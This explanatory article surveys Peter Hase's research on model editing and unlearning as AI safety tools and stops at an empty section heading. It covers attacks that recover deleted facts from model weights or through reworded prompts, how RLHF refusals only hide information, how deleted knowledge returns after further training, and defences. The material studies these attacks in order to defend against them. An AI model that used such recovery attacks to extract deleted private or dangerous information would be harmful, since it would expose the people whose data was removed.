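# Peter Hase on model editing and unlearning as tools for AI safety

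## What are model editing and unlearning, and why does Peter Hase want them to work?

Model editing and unlearning change what a trained language model has learned. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of text, and in the process it also learns facts, such as who governs which country, what a singer's last album was, and sometimes a private person's phone number. Model editing is a small, targeted change to the model, meant to alter one such fact and whatever follows from it. Unlearning removes chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest.

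Peter Hase has worked on editing since 2021, when he published *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, and on unlearning since 2023, when he published a paper on deleting sensitive information. He also published a paper in 2023 on whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps anyone to edit it, and a critique of the editing problem itself in 2024. He studied statistics at Duke University, then took a doctorate in computer science at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill under Mohit Bansal, with internships at Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. He graduated in 2024 and then did a residency at the AI company Anthropic, according to his *About Me* page. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research, now lists him as a Senior Science Associate working on its interpretability and trustworthy-AI programmes, and as a Visiting Research Scientist at Stanford.

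Nearly all of this is joint work, and the authorship of two unlearning papers is easy to mix up. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) has 14 authors, with Sijia Liu first and Hase sixth, according to the reference list of *RA$^2$* (2026), a later unlearning paper. Hase lists it among his publications in *Papers + Code*. Hase did not co-write *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), which is by Fazl Barez and colleagues. The "Open Problems" item in the slides of Hase's talk *AI Safety Through Interpretable and Controllable Language Models* is a third paper, a long 2024 research agenda led by Usman Anwar, to which Hase contributed.

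### What an edit changes

Training a language model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine everything the model does. When someone types a question, the model turns the words into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them using its own weights. The intermediate values are called hidden states. They exist only while the model is processing that input, whereas the weights stay the same from question to question. The model contains nothing like an encyclopaedia entry, so it holds the fact that Paris is the capital of France only in the sense that its weights reliably lead from the question to the answer.

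An edit starts from a fact in three parts. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, use the example of a subject (Beyoncé), a relation (latest album) and an object (*Cowboy Carter*). The editor writes a prompt that calls for the object, such as "Beyoncé's latest album is", and adjusts the weights until the model completes it with the new title instead of the old one. In the plainest version this is just a little more training on a single example. Writing θ for the weights, the editor raises

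p_θ(*Cowboy Carter* | "Beyoncé's latest album is"),

the probability that the model gives to the new object after that prompt. Each step nudges the weights in whatever direction makes the wanted answer likelier, and 20 to 40 steps are often enough.

Correcting a model's answer to one prompt is the easy part of editing. In Hase's talk, a correction to a model that classifies vipers as invertebrates must carry over to a rewording ("the viper is a vertebrate") and to a consequence ("vipers have brains"). It must also leave unrelated facts ("Chile is a country") and neighbouring ones ("vipers are venomous") unchanged, and the neighbouring ones are harder to preserve. The scope of an edit is the set of other questions whose answers should change, and its ripple effects are the resulting changes in related beliefs. A method that changes one album title and nothing else may look precise, but it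 has failed if the model still describes the older record as Beyoncé's most recent work.

Unlearning originated separately from editing, when computer scientists posed the problem of removing the influence of particular training examples, ideally leaving the model as if it had never seen them. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, argue that this framing fits language models badly, because the problem there is an unwanted output, which may come in reply to an innocent question. Editing methods change particular outputs for particular inputs, so they treat deletion as a kind of edit with no new fact to write in. The editor can push the probability of the old answer towards zero, train the model to reply "I don't know", or overwrite the answer with something else.

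Editing and unlearning overlap heavily but not completely. Correcting an album title is editing, but nobody would call it unlearning. Conversely, Hase writes in his *Research Statement* that he wants models to unlearn dangerous capabilities, such as helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks, and these can't be neatly broken down into subjects, relations and objects.

### Why act on the weights at all

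A standard way to stop a model from giving out harmful information is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Raters mark down instructions for a weapon, for example, and the model learns to decline requests for them. Patil and colleagues object that a model that declines may still contain the instructions. Adversarial prompts, worded to get round the refusal, kept working on models after RLHF, and they could hardly have done so if training had erased the information. In *Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, the slides of his 2024 thesis defence, Hase writes that such training "appears to hide rather than remove" the information.

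RLHF also changes the weights, but it aims to change how the model answers, while editing aims to change the information the model stores. The argument against RLHF is good, but it doesn't show that editing works any better. Patil and colleagues themselves recovered up to 38% of the facts that an editing method had supposedly deleted.

Their next reason concerns models whose developers publish the weights. Anyone with the technical skill can then inspect the hidden states for traces of an answer that the model would never write out. A company can put a filter in front of a model it runs on its own servers, but not in front of a copy on somebody else's computer, so any protection for that copy has to be in the weights. This seems to me the strongest of the reasons, because so few of the alternatives work once the weights are public.

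Privacy law is another reason to want unlearning to work. Regulations may require a developer to remove a person's information on request, and Patil and colleagues doubt that RLHF would satisfy such a rule. In 2023 they wrote only that the law could require this, and that "deleting" has no settled meaning for a language model as it does for a database. Hase later wrote in a research statement, without qualification, that regulation in the United States and Europe requires that private information can be deleted from AI systems. The more cautious 2023 claim is safer to rely on, because it is unclear what a duty to delete requires until somebody decides what counts as deletion.

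Another reason is cost. Training a large model is expensive, and developers find errors one at a time, so nobody wants to retrain for each one. Hase calls this the "usual argument" and adds his own doubt about retraining, "would this even work?" His slides show four statements about the chemist Mary L. Good, all marked wrong in March 2023. In February 2024, two were still wrong. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a newer model does not necessarily correct a particular mistake.

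One could also intervene on the hidden states instead of the weights, by holding some internal value fixed while the model answers. In a 2024 interview on episode 35 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hase grants that this is a good way to test what a hidden state represents. But he objects that holding a value fixed for one input changes nothing for the next, and that nobody can sensibly do it for every input. A change to the weights lasts, and one can check its consequences across other questions.

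### From facts to values

Hase's aims extend beyond facts like album titles and phone numbers. In the impact section of the 2024 paper, he and his colleagues write that the most ambitious goal of editing is to control what language models believe to be true, including their beliefs about moral values and which goals are worth pursuing. They expect this control to be important for making AI systems safe and adaptable. Hase writes in his research statement that he hopes models will report their beliefs and reasoning faithfully in ordinary language, and that people will use these reports to confirm that a model works as intended or to step in and fix an individual failure.

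Hase uses the word "belief" because he finds "fact" and "knowledge" awkward for information that may be false. He borrows a thin notion of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a belief is an informational state separate from any motivational state. Beliefs are an attractive point of control because one belief can affect many answers. In an example from Hase's talk, a model that believes mammals have belly buttons answers correctly that whales have them, but incorrectly that platypuses do too. Correcting the general belief should also correct the particular answers, including those that nobody thought to test.

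Hase's editing experiments so far concern plain facts, such as where somebody studied, rather than beliefs about which goals are worthy. Believing that a goal is worthy is also different from having that goal, and the two are separate by Dennett's definition. Editing might get a model to affirm that honesty matters without making it more honest. The aim may still be sound, but success at editing facts such as album titles would be weak evidence for it.

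### Should anyone edit models?

In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* (2023), Yuval Pinter and Michael Elhadad, computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University, argue that model editing is misconceived as a practice, however well any single method performs.

They begin with the premise that a language model is a store of facts. Training rewards plausible continuations, so if most people wrote that Los Angeles was the capital of California, we should expect a model to write it too. Running the same prompt twice can produce contradictory answers. Models are also unreliable on facts that appear rarely in the training text. Some questions have no correct answer to write in. Editing the answer to "Which government agency faked the moon landing?" can't fix the problem, because the question assumes something false.

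The next problem is scale, which gives the paper its title. Wikidata, a public database of facts, held 107,323,022 notable items in October 2023, and the world changes too fast for editors to keep up. Choosing which facts to edit also introduces bias. Obscure facts are easier to alter by accident, and checks for damage are less likely to cover them. Edits also have logical consequences, called ripple effects. A model told that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also conclude that he is the sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. Keeping beliefs consistent in this way can be NP-hard even in systems built from explicit logical rules, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Pinter and Elhadad conclude that editing will keep a model's beliefs only roughly consistent.

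Their main alternative is retrieval, in which the model looks up relevant documents from an outside collection before answering. Updating a fact then means updating a database, and the model can cite its source. They also discuss continual training on new material, and concept erasure, which removes a broad attribute such as gender from a model's internal representations. They acknowledge retrieval's limits, noting that in one test GPT-3 often gave an outdated answer from its own weights even when given current information. They accept editing as a tool for studying how models work and for checking robustness.

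Hase and colleagues reply briefly in the 2024 paper. They say they criticise editing from the standpoint that it is "a necessary and important research direction", because models should be able to learn new facts over time and people should be able to control individual beliefs in them. Here they state a purpose more than they offer a rebuttal, and they don't answer the argument from scale. The two papers are close on how difficult the problem is, since Hase and colleagues go on to list twelve open problems of their own.

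Pinter and Elhadad have the stronger case on keeping a model's facts up to date, and later evidence mostly supports them. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that methods with near-perfect scores in artificial tests did far worse under realistic question answering, and failed drastically after only 1,000 edits in a row. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds that even successful edits may rely on shortcuts that leave the meaning of the fact untouched. In the comparisons in *BetaEdit* (2026), some methods hold up over thousands of successive edits while others fall to zero, but thousands is still far fewer than a hundred million. Keeping corrections outside the model avoids part of the problem. Stanford Engineering's *How do we fix and update large language models?* describes one such design, a "notebook" in which 10,000 updates are less likely to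 interfere with one another than they would be inside the weights.

Some of these objections are weaker than they seem, though. Somebody has to choose which documents go into a retrieval system, so retrieval is also subject to selection bias. The GPT-3 result even supports editing, since the outdated fact in the model's weights caused the problem.

Retrieval does not help with deletion, because adding a document to a database does not remove a phone number or a weapon recipe from the weights, and anyone who downloads the model can leave the database behind. Concept erasure, as Pinter and Elhadad describe it, has the same weakness, since it works on the model's representations after the fact and does not modify the model itself. Removing such information from an existing model requires changing its weights, and to that extent "necessary" is the right word. But the need could be real even if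 every available method falls short. Hase himself told AXRP that editing individual beliefs is going to be "a little harder" than people have given it credit for.

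## Can knowledge be deleted from a language model so that it cannot be recovered?

The evidence so far suggests that knowledge cannot be reliably deleted from a language model. Researchers usually checked a deletion by asking the edited model the original question and seeing whether it still gave the old answer. In 2023, Patil and colleagues used a more demanding test, which was whether a determined attacker could still extract the answer. They found that attackers could often recover answers deleted with the editing methods of the time.

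### What counts as a failed deletion

Suppose an attacker wants the answer to a sensitive question and can collect a list of candidate answers from the model. The length of that list is the attack budget, B. The attack succeeds if the deleted answer is anywhere on the list, even if the attacker can't tell which entry it is.

Earlier work had mostly set B at 1, so an attack succeeded only if its single guess was correct. Patil and colleagues thought this too strict for three kinds of attacker. A thief may be able to check each candidate, as with passwords on an account. A harasser can write to ten possible email addresses without knowing which is right. The "attacker" might also be a regulator or the person whose work address the developer promised to delete. Either would already know the address, and would probably not be satisfied if it still appeared in a list of twenty candidates.

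For N deleted facts, the success rate is

AttackSuccess@B = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ∈ Cᵢ],

where yᵢ is the deleted answer to question i, Cᵢ is the list of B candidates, and 1[…] equals 1 if the answer is on the list and 0 if it isn't. In other words, it is the share of deleted facts that the attacker gets back. A developer could bring it to zero by wrecking the model, so the full aim is to minimise

AttackSuccess@B + λ · Damage,

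where λ sets how much lost knowledge matters compared with leaked knowledge. The paper leaves λ open, because it depends on what a leak would cost in a particular use, and reports recovery and damage separately.

Whitebox attackers have the weights and can inspect the hidden states, like anyone who downloads an open model. Blackbox attackers can only send prompts and read the replies.

The main experiments used GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and harmless facts in place of real secrets. To make sure the model had each fact before deleting it, the researchers kept only prompts that GPT-J answered correctly. They also required each answer to be one token long (a word or a piece of one). This left 587 facts from CounterFact, a set of sentences to complete, and 454 from zsRE, a set of short questions based on Wikipedia. They deleted one fact at a time, using either ROME, which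 rewrites feed-forward weights in a single layer, or MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers.

### What the attackers got back

With B at 20, whitebox attacks recovered 38% of the deleted CounterFact answers and blackbox attacks recovered 29%, even though the deletions had worked by the ordinary measures. After ROME edited GPT-J to reply with the meaningless word "dummy", the model almost always did so, and its accuracy on randomly chosen other facts fell by less than one percentage point.

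When the answer is a country or a language, someone with no access to the model would sometimes get it right within twenty guesses. Luck is a weaker explanation for the result with a single guess (B = 1), where an attacker still recovered 18% of the answers.

Simply lowering the probability of the old answer did somewhat better, leaving 25% of the answers open to a whitebox attack and 23% to a blackbox one, but it did more damage to neighbouring facts. Training the model to reply "I don't know", which is closer to what a developer would want, did worse than "dummy" and left 56% open to a whitebox attack. The highest figure for the standard approach in the main results was 89%, for MEMIT on zsRE.

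Deleted answers seem to be recoverable for two reasons. First, a model forms its answer layer by layer, and these edits targeted its final output. The deleted answer was often still prominent in the hidden states of intermediate layers and disappeared only in the last ones. Second, an edit made with one wording of a question carries over to most rewordings but not all, so a blackbox attacker can recover the answer with a rewording that the edit doesn't cover.

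### Defences that worked on some attacks

If traces remain in the middle layers, the natural response is to delete there too. At each layer one can translate the hidden state into a set of probabilities for the next word. The Max-Entropy defence changes the weights so that these probabilities are as even as possible, by maximising

H = −Σ_y D_y log D_y

at each chosen layer, where D_y is the probability of word y. H is largest when every word is equally likely, and then the deleted answer no longer stands out.

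The table gives recovery rates for GPT-J at B = 20, taking the more successful of the two whitebox attacks in each case.

| Method and dataset | Whitebox, "dummy" reply | Blackbox, "dummy" reply | Whitebox, Max-Entropy | Blackbox, Max-Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 37.7% | 29.0% | 2.4% | 27.9% |
| ROME, zsRE | 59.1% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 18.5% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 72.6% | 49.3% | 39.0% | 50.8% |
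| MEMIT, zsRE | 88.6% | 29.3% | 39.9% | 29.7% |

With ROME, the defence nearly stopped the whitebox attacks and did little further damage to the model. With MEMIT, whitebox attacks still recovered the deleted information about 40% of the time. The defence barely reduced the success of blackbox attacks, and on zsRE with ROME their success rate rose.

Hase writes in his research statement that a new unlearning method lowered attack success "from 59% to 2%". This appears to be the zsRE result with ROME, where the success rate of one whitebox attack fell from 59.1% to 2.4%. The claim is accurate, but he cites the largest improvement in the table and omits the blackbox attacks, which still recovered 18.5% of the same facts.

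The researchers also tried including rewordings of the question in the edit, but this protected only against those rewordings. Editing more aggressively reduced blackbox recovery but changed accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points.

The good result only partly carried over to other models. On Llama-2-7B, with ROME and Max-Entropy, whitebox recovery stayed below 5%, but blackbox recovery was 53%. On the older GPT2-XL, blackbox recovery was about 5%, but one whitebox attack succeeded 41% of the time.

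Patil and colleagues call deletion a "tractable but difficult problem". The evidence for "tractable" comes mostly from ROME and whitebox attacks, and "difficult" seems better supported. Patil and colleagues suspect that defences may always lag behind new attacks, as in other areas of security. Even if the best rate, 2.4%, held, around 240 of every 10,000 people who asked for a deletion would still be exposed.

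### Models that also take images

Attackers can also use photographs to extract information, since a model may be able to name a street from a picture of it. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (Patil, Sung, Hase and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set called UnLOK-VQA, which has 500 questions about images. Each comes with reworded questions and altered images to check whether a deletion holds, and with neighbouring questions to check whether it damaged other knowledge. The paper tests deletion on LLaVA-v1.5, using facts the model learned in its original training.

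The baseline deletion only lowered the probability of the right answer. At B = 20, attackers recovered 32% of the deleted answers by changing the image, 39% by changing the question and 45.5% by changing both. The best defence, which again worked on the hidden states as well as the output, cut the recovery rate for the combined attack to 15.7%.

In the paper's headline whitebox result, the defence cut the recovery rate from 30% to 3.6% against the attack it was designed to stop. Another whitebox attack still had a recovery rate of 13.3%. Training the edited model on unrelated data also made recovery rise again, although the paper gives two figures, 12.1% and 5.2%, for what looks like the same test.

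Max-Entropy, the strongest whitebox defence for GPT-J under ROME, was much weaker than the best defence here: attackers could recover 43.1% of answers by changing both the image and the question. So a developer can't assume that a defence that works well on one model will work as well on another. The larger version of LLaVA resisted attack better than the smaller one, and the paper suggests that scale may help. But it compared only two sizes (7 and 13 billion weights) under one deletion method, which is weak evidence that much larger models would be safer.

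### How much has to go

Removing a single answer is the simplest version of the problem. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a review that Hase co-wrote in 2024 and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, defines unlearning more broadly as efficiently removing the influence of chosen targets and the abilities that depend on them, while leaving everything else intact.

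In the common mathematical version, a developer supplies a forget set D_f and a retain set D_r and looks for weights θ that minimise

E_{D_f}[ℓ(y_f | x; θ)] + λ E_{D_r}[ℓ(y | x; θ)].

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the desired reply becomes less likely, and E is an average over the examples in a set. For a question x in the forget set, the desired reply y_f might be "I don't know", while for a question in the retain set it is the normal answer y. A larger λ puts more weight on preserving what the model should keep.

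Somebody still has to decide what goes into each set, and the review finds that earlier work often drew no clear boundary. A model may have learned about Harry Potter from the novels or from fans discussing them online, so removing the novels alone may not be enough. A developer who wants a model to forget economics may want it to keep econometrics. (Hase has a more basic objection to forget and retain sets, which concerns what the model should believe afterwards.)

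The review recommends tests designed to expose failures, including reworded questions, questions that take several steps of reasoning, and questions in other languages. Other languages matter because unlearning from English examples may not carry over to them. The ideal comparison would be a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted material, but this is usually too expensive for large models.

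Even so, the review concludes that unlearning "will be a valuable tool for making LLMs more trustworthy" if the field changes its approach. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission called for the destruction of WW International's weight-loss app because the underlying model contained children's health information obtained illegally. If unlearning worked well enough, a company in that position might be able to remove the data and keep the model.

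Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, are also fairly hopeful about privacy, which they consider the most viable application, though they note that the law treats deletion as yes-or-no while the available checks can only give probabilities. They are much more doubtful about removing dangerous capabilities. Unlike a phone number, which is one identifiable item, the ability to attack a computer system draws on ordinary programming knowledge that a useful model has to keep. After unlearning, a model might rebuild the dangerous ability from this harmless knowledge.

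Removing the parts as well has a drawback, because a model with no understanding of security flaws may be unable to avoid them in the code it writes. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be only one component of a safety system. Their review argues for this limit but doesn't measure how often models actually rebuild the knowledge they have lost.

Hase raises the same difficulty in his research statement, where he asks what it means to fully unlearn something if the model retains related knowledge that could help to recover it. The answer depends on the standard. By the 2023 test, the deletion fails whenever the answer is on the attacker's list, however it got there. By the retraining standard, it may still have succeeded, because a model that never saw the material might have worked out the same answer. The difference hardly matters for a phone number, which nobody can deduce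 from general knowledge, but it matters a great deal for weapons and cyberattacks.

### Whether deleted knowledge comes back

Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further. TWIML's podcast episode *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in LLMs with Peter Hase* (April 2024) covers the importance of deleting sensitive information from weights. It also covers Hase's finding that models trained on school-level science questions could answer college-level ones. According to the episode's summary, this "easy-to-hard generalization" could make releasing open models riskier, presumably because people could draw out advanced abilities using only simple training material.

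Experiments from 2026 mostly find that unlearned knowledge returns with further training. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers teach a model biographies of invented authors and then try to remove them. After unlearning with several standard methods, the model rapidly recovered the biographies when trained further. A new method, DareU, resisted recovery better, but not as well as a model retrained without the biographies. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), further training restored much of the lost knowledge but never all of it, and less came back when the researchers had removed 30–50% of the material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that forgotten content can resurface even after training on harmless data that doesn't contain it.

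If researchers train a model on the facts they removed, it will learn them again, but so would a model that had never learned them. Relearning the facts is evidence that some trace of them remained only if it happens faster than learning them for the first time.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) makes that comparison, using artificial grammars instead of facts. The researchers suppressed some of a grammar's rules through further training, then timed how long the network took to relearn them. It relearned rules above the grammar's lowest level much faster than an untrained network learned them, so some knowledge of those rules had survived. But this advantage disappeared when the suppressing training went on long enough. This is the most encouraging of the recent results, because it suggests that real erasure is possible but takes much longer than changing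 what the model says. The experiment did not test whether this holds for facts in a large language model.

The benchmarks may also make unlearning look easier than it is. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that knowledge added in a late round of training collapses much more quickly under unlearning than knowledge from the original training. Models learn about TOFU's invented authors in a late round, but real phone numbers and weapon recipes mostly come from the original training, as do the facts in UnLOK-VQA.

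In his research statement, Hase suggests using metalearning to train a model so that a deletion survives later changes to its weights or unusual prompts. Other researchers have since built similar defences, and *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes several that simulate later training during unlearning. It also reports that two models can be about equally slow to relearn the deleted material while one of them is substantially worse at learning new tasks. A developer could therefore get a good score for durable deletion by producing a model that is bad at learning in general.

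Protection can also be narrow. In the comments on the LessWrong post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, one participant confirmed that a well-known method of this type failed against a kind of training it wasn't designed to resist, though he expected that its developers could adapt it. Another, who had worked on the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge, replied that there had been "unwarranted confidence" in existing unlearning techniques.

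### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

Patil and colleagues claimed in 2023 that model editing was the most promising way to delete sensitive information, ahead of changing the training data. They argued that finding everything sensitive in the data may be very difficult, and that checking the result of cleaning it requires expensive retraining.

The main evidence on the other side is *Deep Ignorance* (2025). According to its subtitle, filtering pretraining data "builds tamper-resistant safeguards" into open models. Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers, writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, on a LessWrong-affiliated page, that a model that never learned the material is unlikely to help much even when all its refusals are gone. He reports that simple filtering seems effective at preventing unsafe knowledge, with some limitations and open questions.

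When developers know before training that a subject is dangerous, filtering it out of the training data now seems more promising than editing the model later. Filtering aims to produce a model that never saw the material, which unlearning tries to imitate after training. But a filtered model still learns ordinary chemistry and programming, so the worry remains that it could combine harmless knowledge into something dangerous.

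But filtering can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained, so it can't help someone who later finds their phone number in one. The 2023 claim is more convincing in these cases, although the editing methods that Patil and colleagues tested would still leave some of the numbers recoverable.

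## Can a model's mistaken belief be corrected by editing its weights?

Editing a language model's weights can reliably correct its answer to a single question, but it has mostly failed to correct other answers that depend on that one. Correcting a belief is harder than deleting one in this respect, because the right answer has to replace the wrong one and related beliefs have to change to match. Hase and his co-authors tested the methods available between 2021 and 2024 and found them poor at updating related beliefs. A newer approach does much better, but it needs tens of thousands of documents for each fact.

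### What happens to the other answers

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, first checked whether models were consistent enough to have beliefs worth editing. Their models had about 100 million weights, which is very small by current standards. On zsRE, the question set later used in the deletion experiments, a model gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 69.5% of the time. On facts about people from Wikidata, the figure was only 25.8%.

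Logical consistency was just as uneven. When a model correctly judged a claim such as "a viper is a vertebrate", it also got the consequence ("a viper has a brain") right 85.6% of the time. A model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models did so only 16.5% of the time. These scores are probably out of date for large models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs.

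The researchers then edited the models either by training them further on the corrected answer or by using a learned optimizer, a second network that takes the mistake and the desired answer and outputs a change to the weights. They trained their own learned optimizer, SLAG, to make edits that carry over to rewordings and consequences, leave other facts unchanged, and still work when several are made in a row.

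For a single edit, ordinary training was hard to beat. It produced the wanted answer at least 98% of the time, and the model got the edit's consequences right in roughly three-quarters of cases. Results were worst for neighbouring facts. After an edit to the awards somebody had won, for example, the model's answer about where that person studied stayed the same only 41–48% of the time, depending on the method. Fewer correct answers were lost than this suggests, because wrong answers were much more likely to change than right ones, often to different wrong answers. Accuracy on randomly chosen facts fell by two or three percentage points.

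Ten edits in a row did far more harm. With ordinary training, 82.7% of the zsRE edits and 56.8% of the Wikidata edits still held at the end. With a learned optimizer trained on one edit at a time, only 0.1% and 0% held, while with one trained on ten, 87.6% and 58.3% did. Even then, only about 7% of the neighbouring Wikidata answers stayed the same. Hase writes in his research statement that previous methods "completely failed to edit multiple facts in a row". That is accurate for the earlier learned optimizers, but ordinary training preserved most of its edits, and on true/false claims it beat SLAG.

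Before this paper, other researchers had usually tested editing by switching the model to another answer that it already rated as plausible. When Hase and colleagues did this with SLAG on zsRE, 97.4% of edits succeeded, compared with 94.5% when they corrected wrong answers to right ones. The 2024 paper cites this as showing that "injecting falsehoods is easier than correcting mistaken beliefs". But the gap is about three points on one dataset, and the model already rated the easier answers as plausible, which may explain the gap better than their falsity does. Even so, a test that turns true answers into false ones doesn't measure how well a method repairs errors.

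To see how far the side effects spread, the researchers took 10,444 true/false claims, flipped the model's answer to each in turn, and recorded which other answers changed. They could not see why one claim affected another. In the worst 5% of cases, flipping one answer made at least 211 correct answers wrong.

### Does it help to know where the fact is?

If edits spill over like this, an obvious remedy is to find where the model stores a fact and change only that part. The designers of ROME and MEMIT reasoned this way, and they chose which layers to edit with a technique called causal tracing. It works as follows:

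1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save the hidden states for every token at every layer.
2. Run the prompt again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". In one example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt once more, but overwrite the hidden state at one token and one layer with the saved version, then let the remaining layers compute as usual.
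4. Measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

In symbols,

Tracing effect = p_θ(o_true | s_noise, r, v_(t,ℓ)) − p_θ(o_true | s_noise, r),

where o_true is the true answer, s_noise is the subject with noise added, r is the relation, and v_(t,ℓ) is the saved hidden state at token t and layer ℓ. A large effect means that this hidden state carried a lot of information about the answer. In practice one restores several adjacent layers together, and here it was five.

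Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the technique really finds the best place to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to overwrite it with a false answer at nine different layers, one at a time. They scored each edit as

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest rise possible. If tracing were a good guide, edits would work best in the layers where it located the fact.

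The tracing results did not predict edit success. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

That comparison is a little weaker as evidence against tracing than it looks. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, so much of the variance probably comes from the last layer doing badly, and tracing had little else to predict. The wider set of experiments, which included MEMIT and ordinary finetuning, provides better evidence. There, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 points.

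Those experiments also tested whether tracing was more useful for other kinds of edit. In Fact Erasure, the editor lowers the probability of the true answer, much like the simplest deletion method. Tracing was almost no help in choosing where to make this edit. In Fact Forcing, the editor trains the model to give the true answer even when noise hides the subject. This edit has no practical use, but it closely matches the conditions of tracing, and it showed the clearest relationship between tracing results and edit success. With finetuning, tracing explained about 3% more of the variance in edit success than the choice of layer alone. Even so, an editor would do better to ignore tracing and always pick an early-to-middle layer.

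Hase offered Filan a tentative explanation in the AXRP interview *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which passes through the whole model. Information builds up gradually, so an editor may be able to insert a new fact before or after the layers where the old one shows up. Hase calls this "speculative" and points to a difficulty. By his recollection, swapping two adjacent layers in BERT, an older model, lowered accuracy by 2–3 points, and swapping the first and last lowered it by about 30. If the order of layers matters that much, it is odd that inserting a fact at layer 5 works about as well as inserting it at layer 15.

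Filan suggested that a belief may not be stored in any single place. Hase agreed that the simple picture was probably wrong, and said researchers now need to trace how one layer passes information to the next and what the next layer does with it. He remains "optimistic" that better causal models will eventually help people edit. The result doesn't rule that out, since it covers only short factual prompts, two models of at most six billion weights, and a few ways of locating facts. Looking inside the model also helped in the deletion work, where it led to the Max-Entropy defence.

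### Checking edits against exact answers

Judging whether an edit spread correctly requires knowing what should have changed, and for real facts people often can't say. In their 2024 paper, Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented facts. They took names and properties from Wikidata and set up dependencies between them, so that, for example, where someone studied made some occupations more likely than others. They then generated a 204-million-token corpus containing 100,000 facts that were true in this invented world, along with some noise, and trained an 83-million-parameter model on it from scratch. The model memorised more than 90% of the facts.

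They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus. It keeps a count of the evidence and updates its probabilities exactly as the rules of probability require. If n_o is the number of sentences giving object o for a subject s and relation r, then

p(o | s, r) = (1 + n_o) / Σ_o′ (1 + n_o′).

The added 1 stops any possible answer from starting at zero. For a property that depends on another, such as occupation on place of study, the Bayesian model averages over the possible schools:

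p(job) = Σ_school p(job | school) × p(school).

Here p(school) comes from the first formula, and p(job | school) from counting the occupations of everybody who studied there.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Suppose there are only two schools, and the corpus has seven sentences placing Ada at the architecture school and one placing her at the music school. The probabilities are (1 + 7)/10 = 0.8 for architecture and (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2 for music. Suppose also that 70% of architecture graduates become architects and 10% become musicians, while for music graduates the figures are 10% and 80%. Then

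p(architect) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58,
p(musician) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24.

Now an edit states that Ada went to the music school, and the Bayesian model counts it as 150 extra sentences. Music rises to 152/160 = 0.95 and architecture falls to 0.05, so

p(architect) = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.13,
p(musician) = 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.765.

A rational agent would now guess that Ada is a musician, without being certain. The real benchmark has 5,000 such cases. Each edit has a weight of either 1,000 sentences or the smallest number of sentences needed to reach a probability of 0.95.

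The researchers edited the language model with rank-1 LoRA finetuning, which leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and trains a small addition to it, built from two lists of numbers. The table covers the edits that should have changed the answer to a related question, as Ada's did. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the language model's answer matched the Bayesian one.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
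|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| A related fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same property of another subject | 91% | 90% |
| A different property of another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edit worked perfectly and didn't affect other subjects, but the model made almost none of the other changes that should have followed. The drop from 97% to 1% most likely happened because the model kept its old answer, which had been right until the new evidence came in, not because the edit scrambled its memory. In one case, the editors changed a woman's place of study to San Salvador University. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make that change. It also didn't come to accept the sentence stating that the new fact "is true".

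Hase and colleagues warn that their model was small. It memorised sentences containing "and", "or" and "not" without apparently learning what the words mean, and a larger model might do better. They also tested only one editing method, though earlier work had found it competitive with ROME. The experiment can't easily distinguish a bad edit from a model that never connected the facts. If the model memorised each person's occupation separately, it may never have learned to infer occupation from education, so the edit would have had no inference to change. The 1% figure is good evidence that an edit can change one sentence without changing what follows from it, but weak evidence about what editing could do in a model that reasons well.

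### Training on documents instead of a sentence

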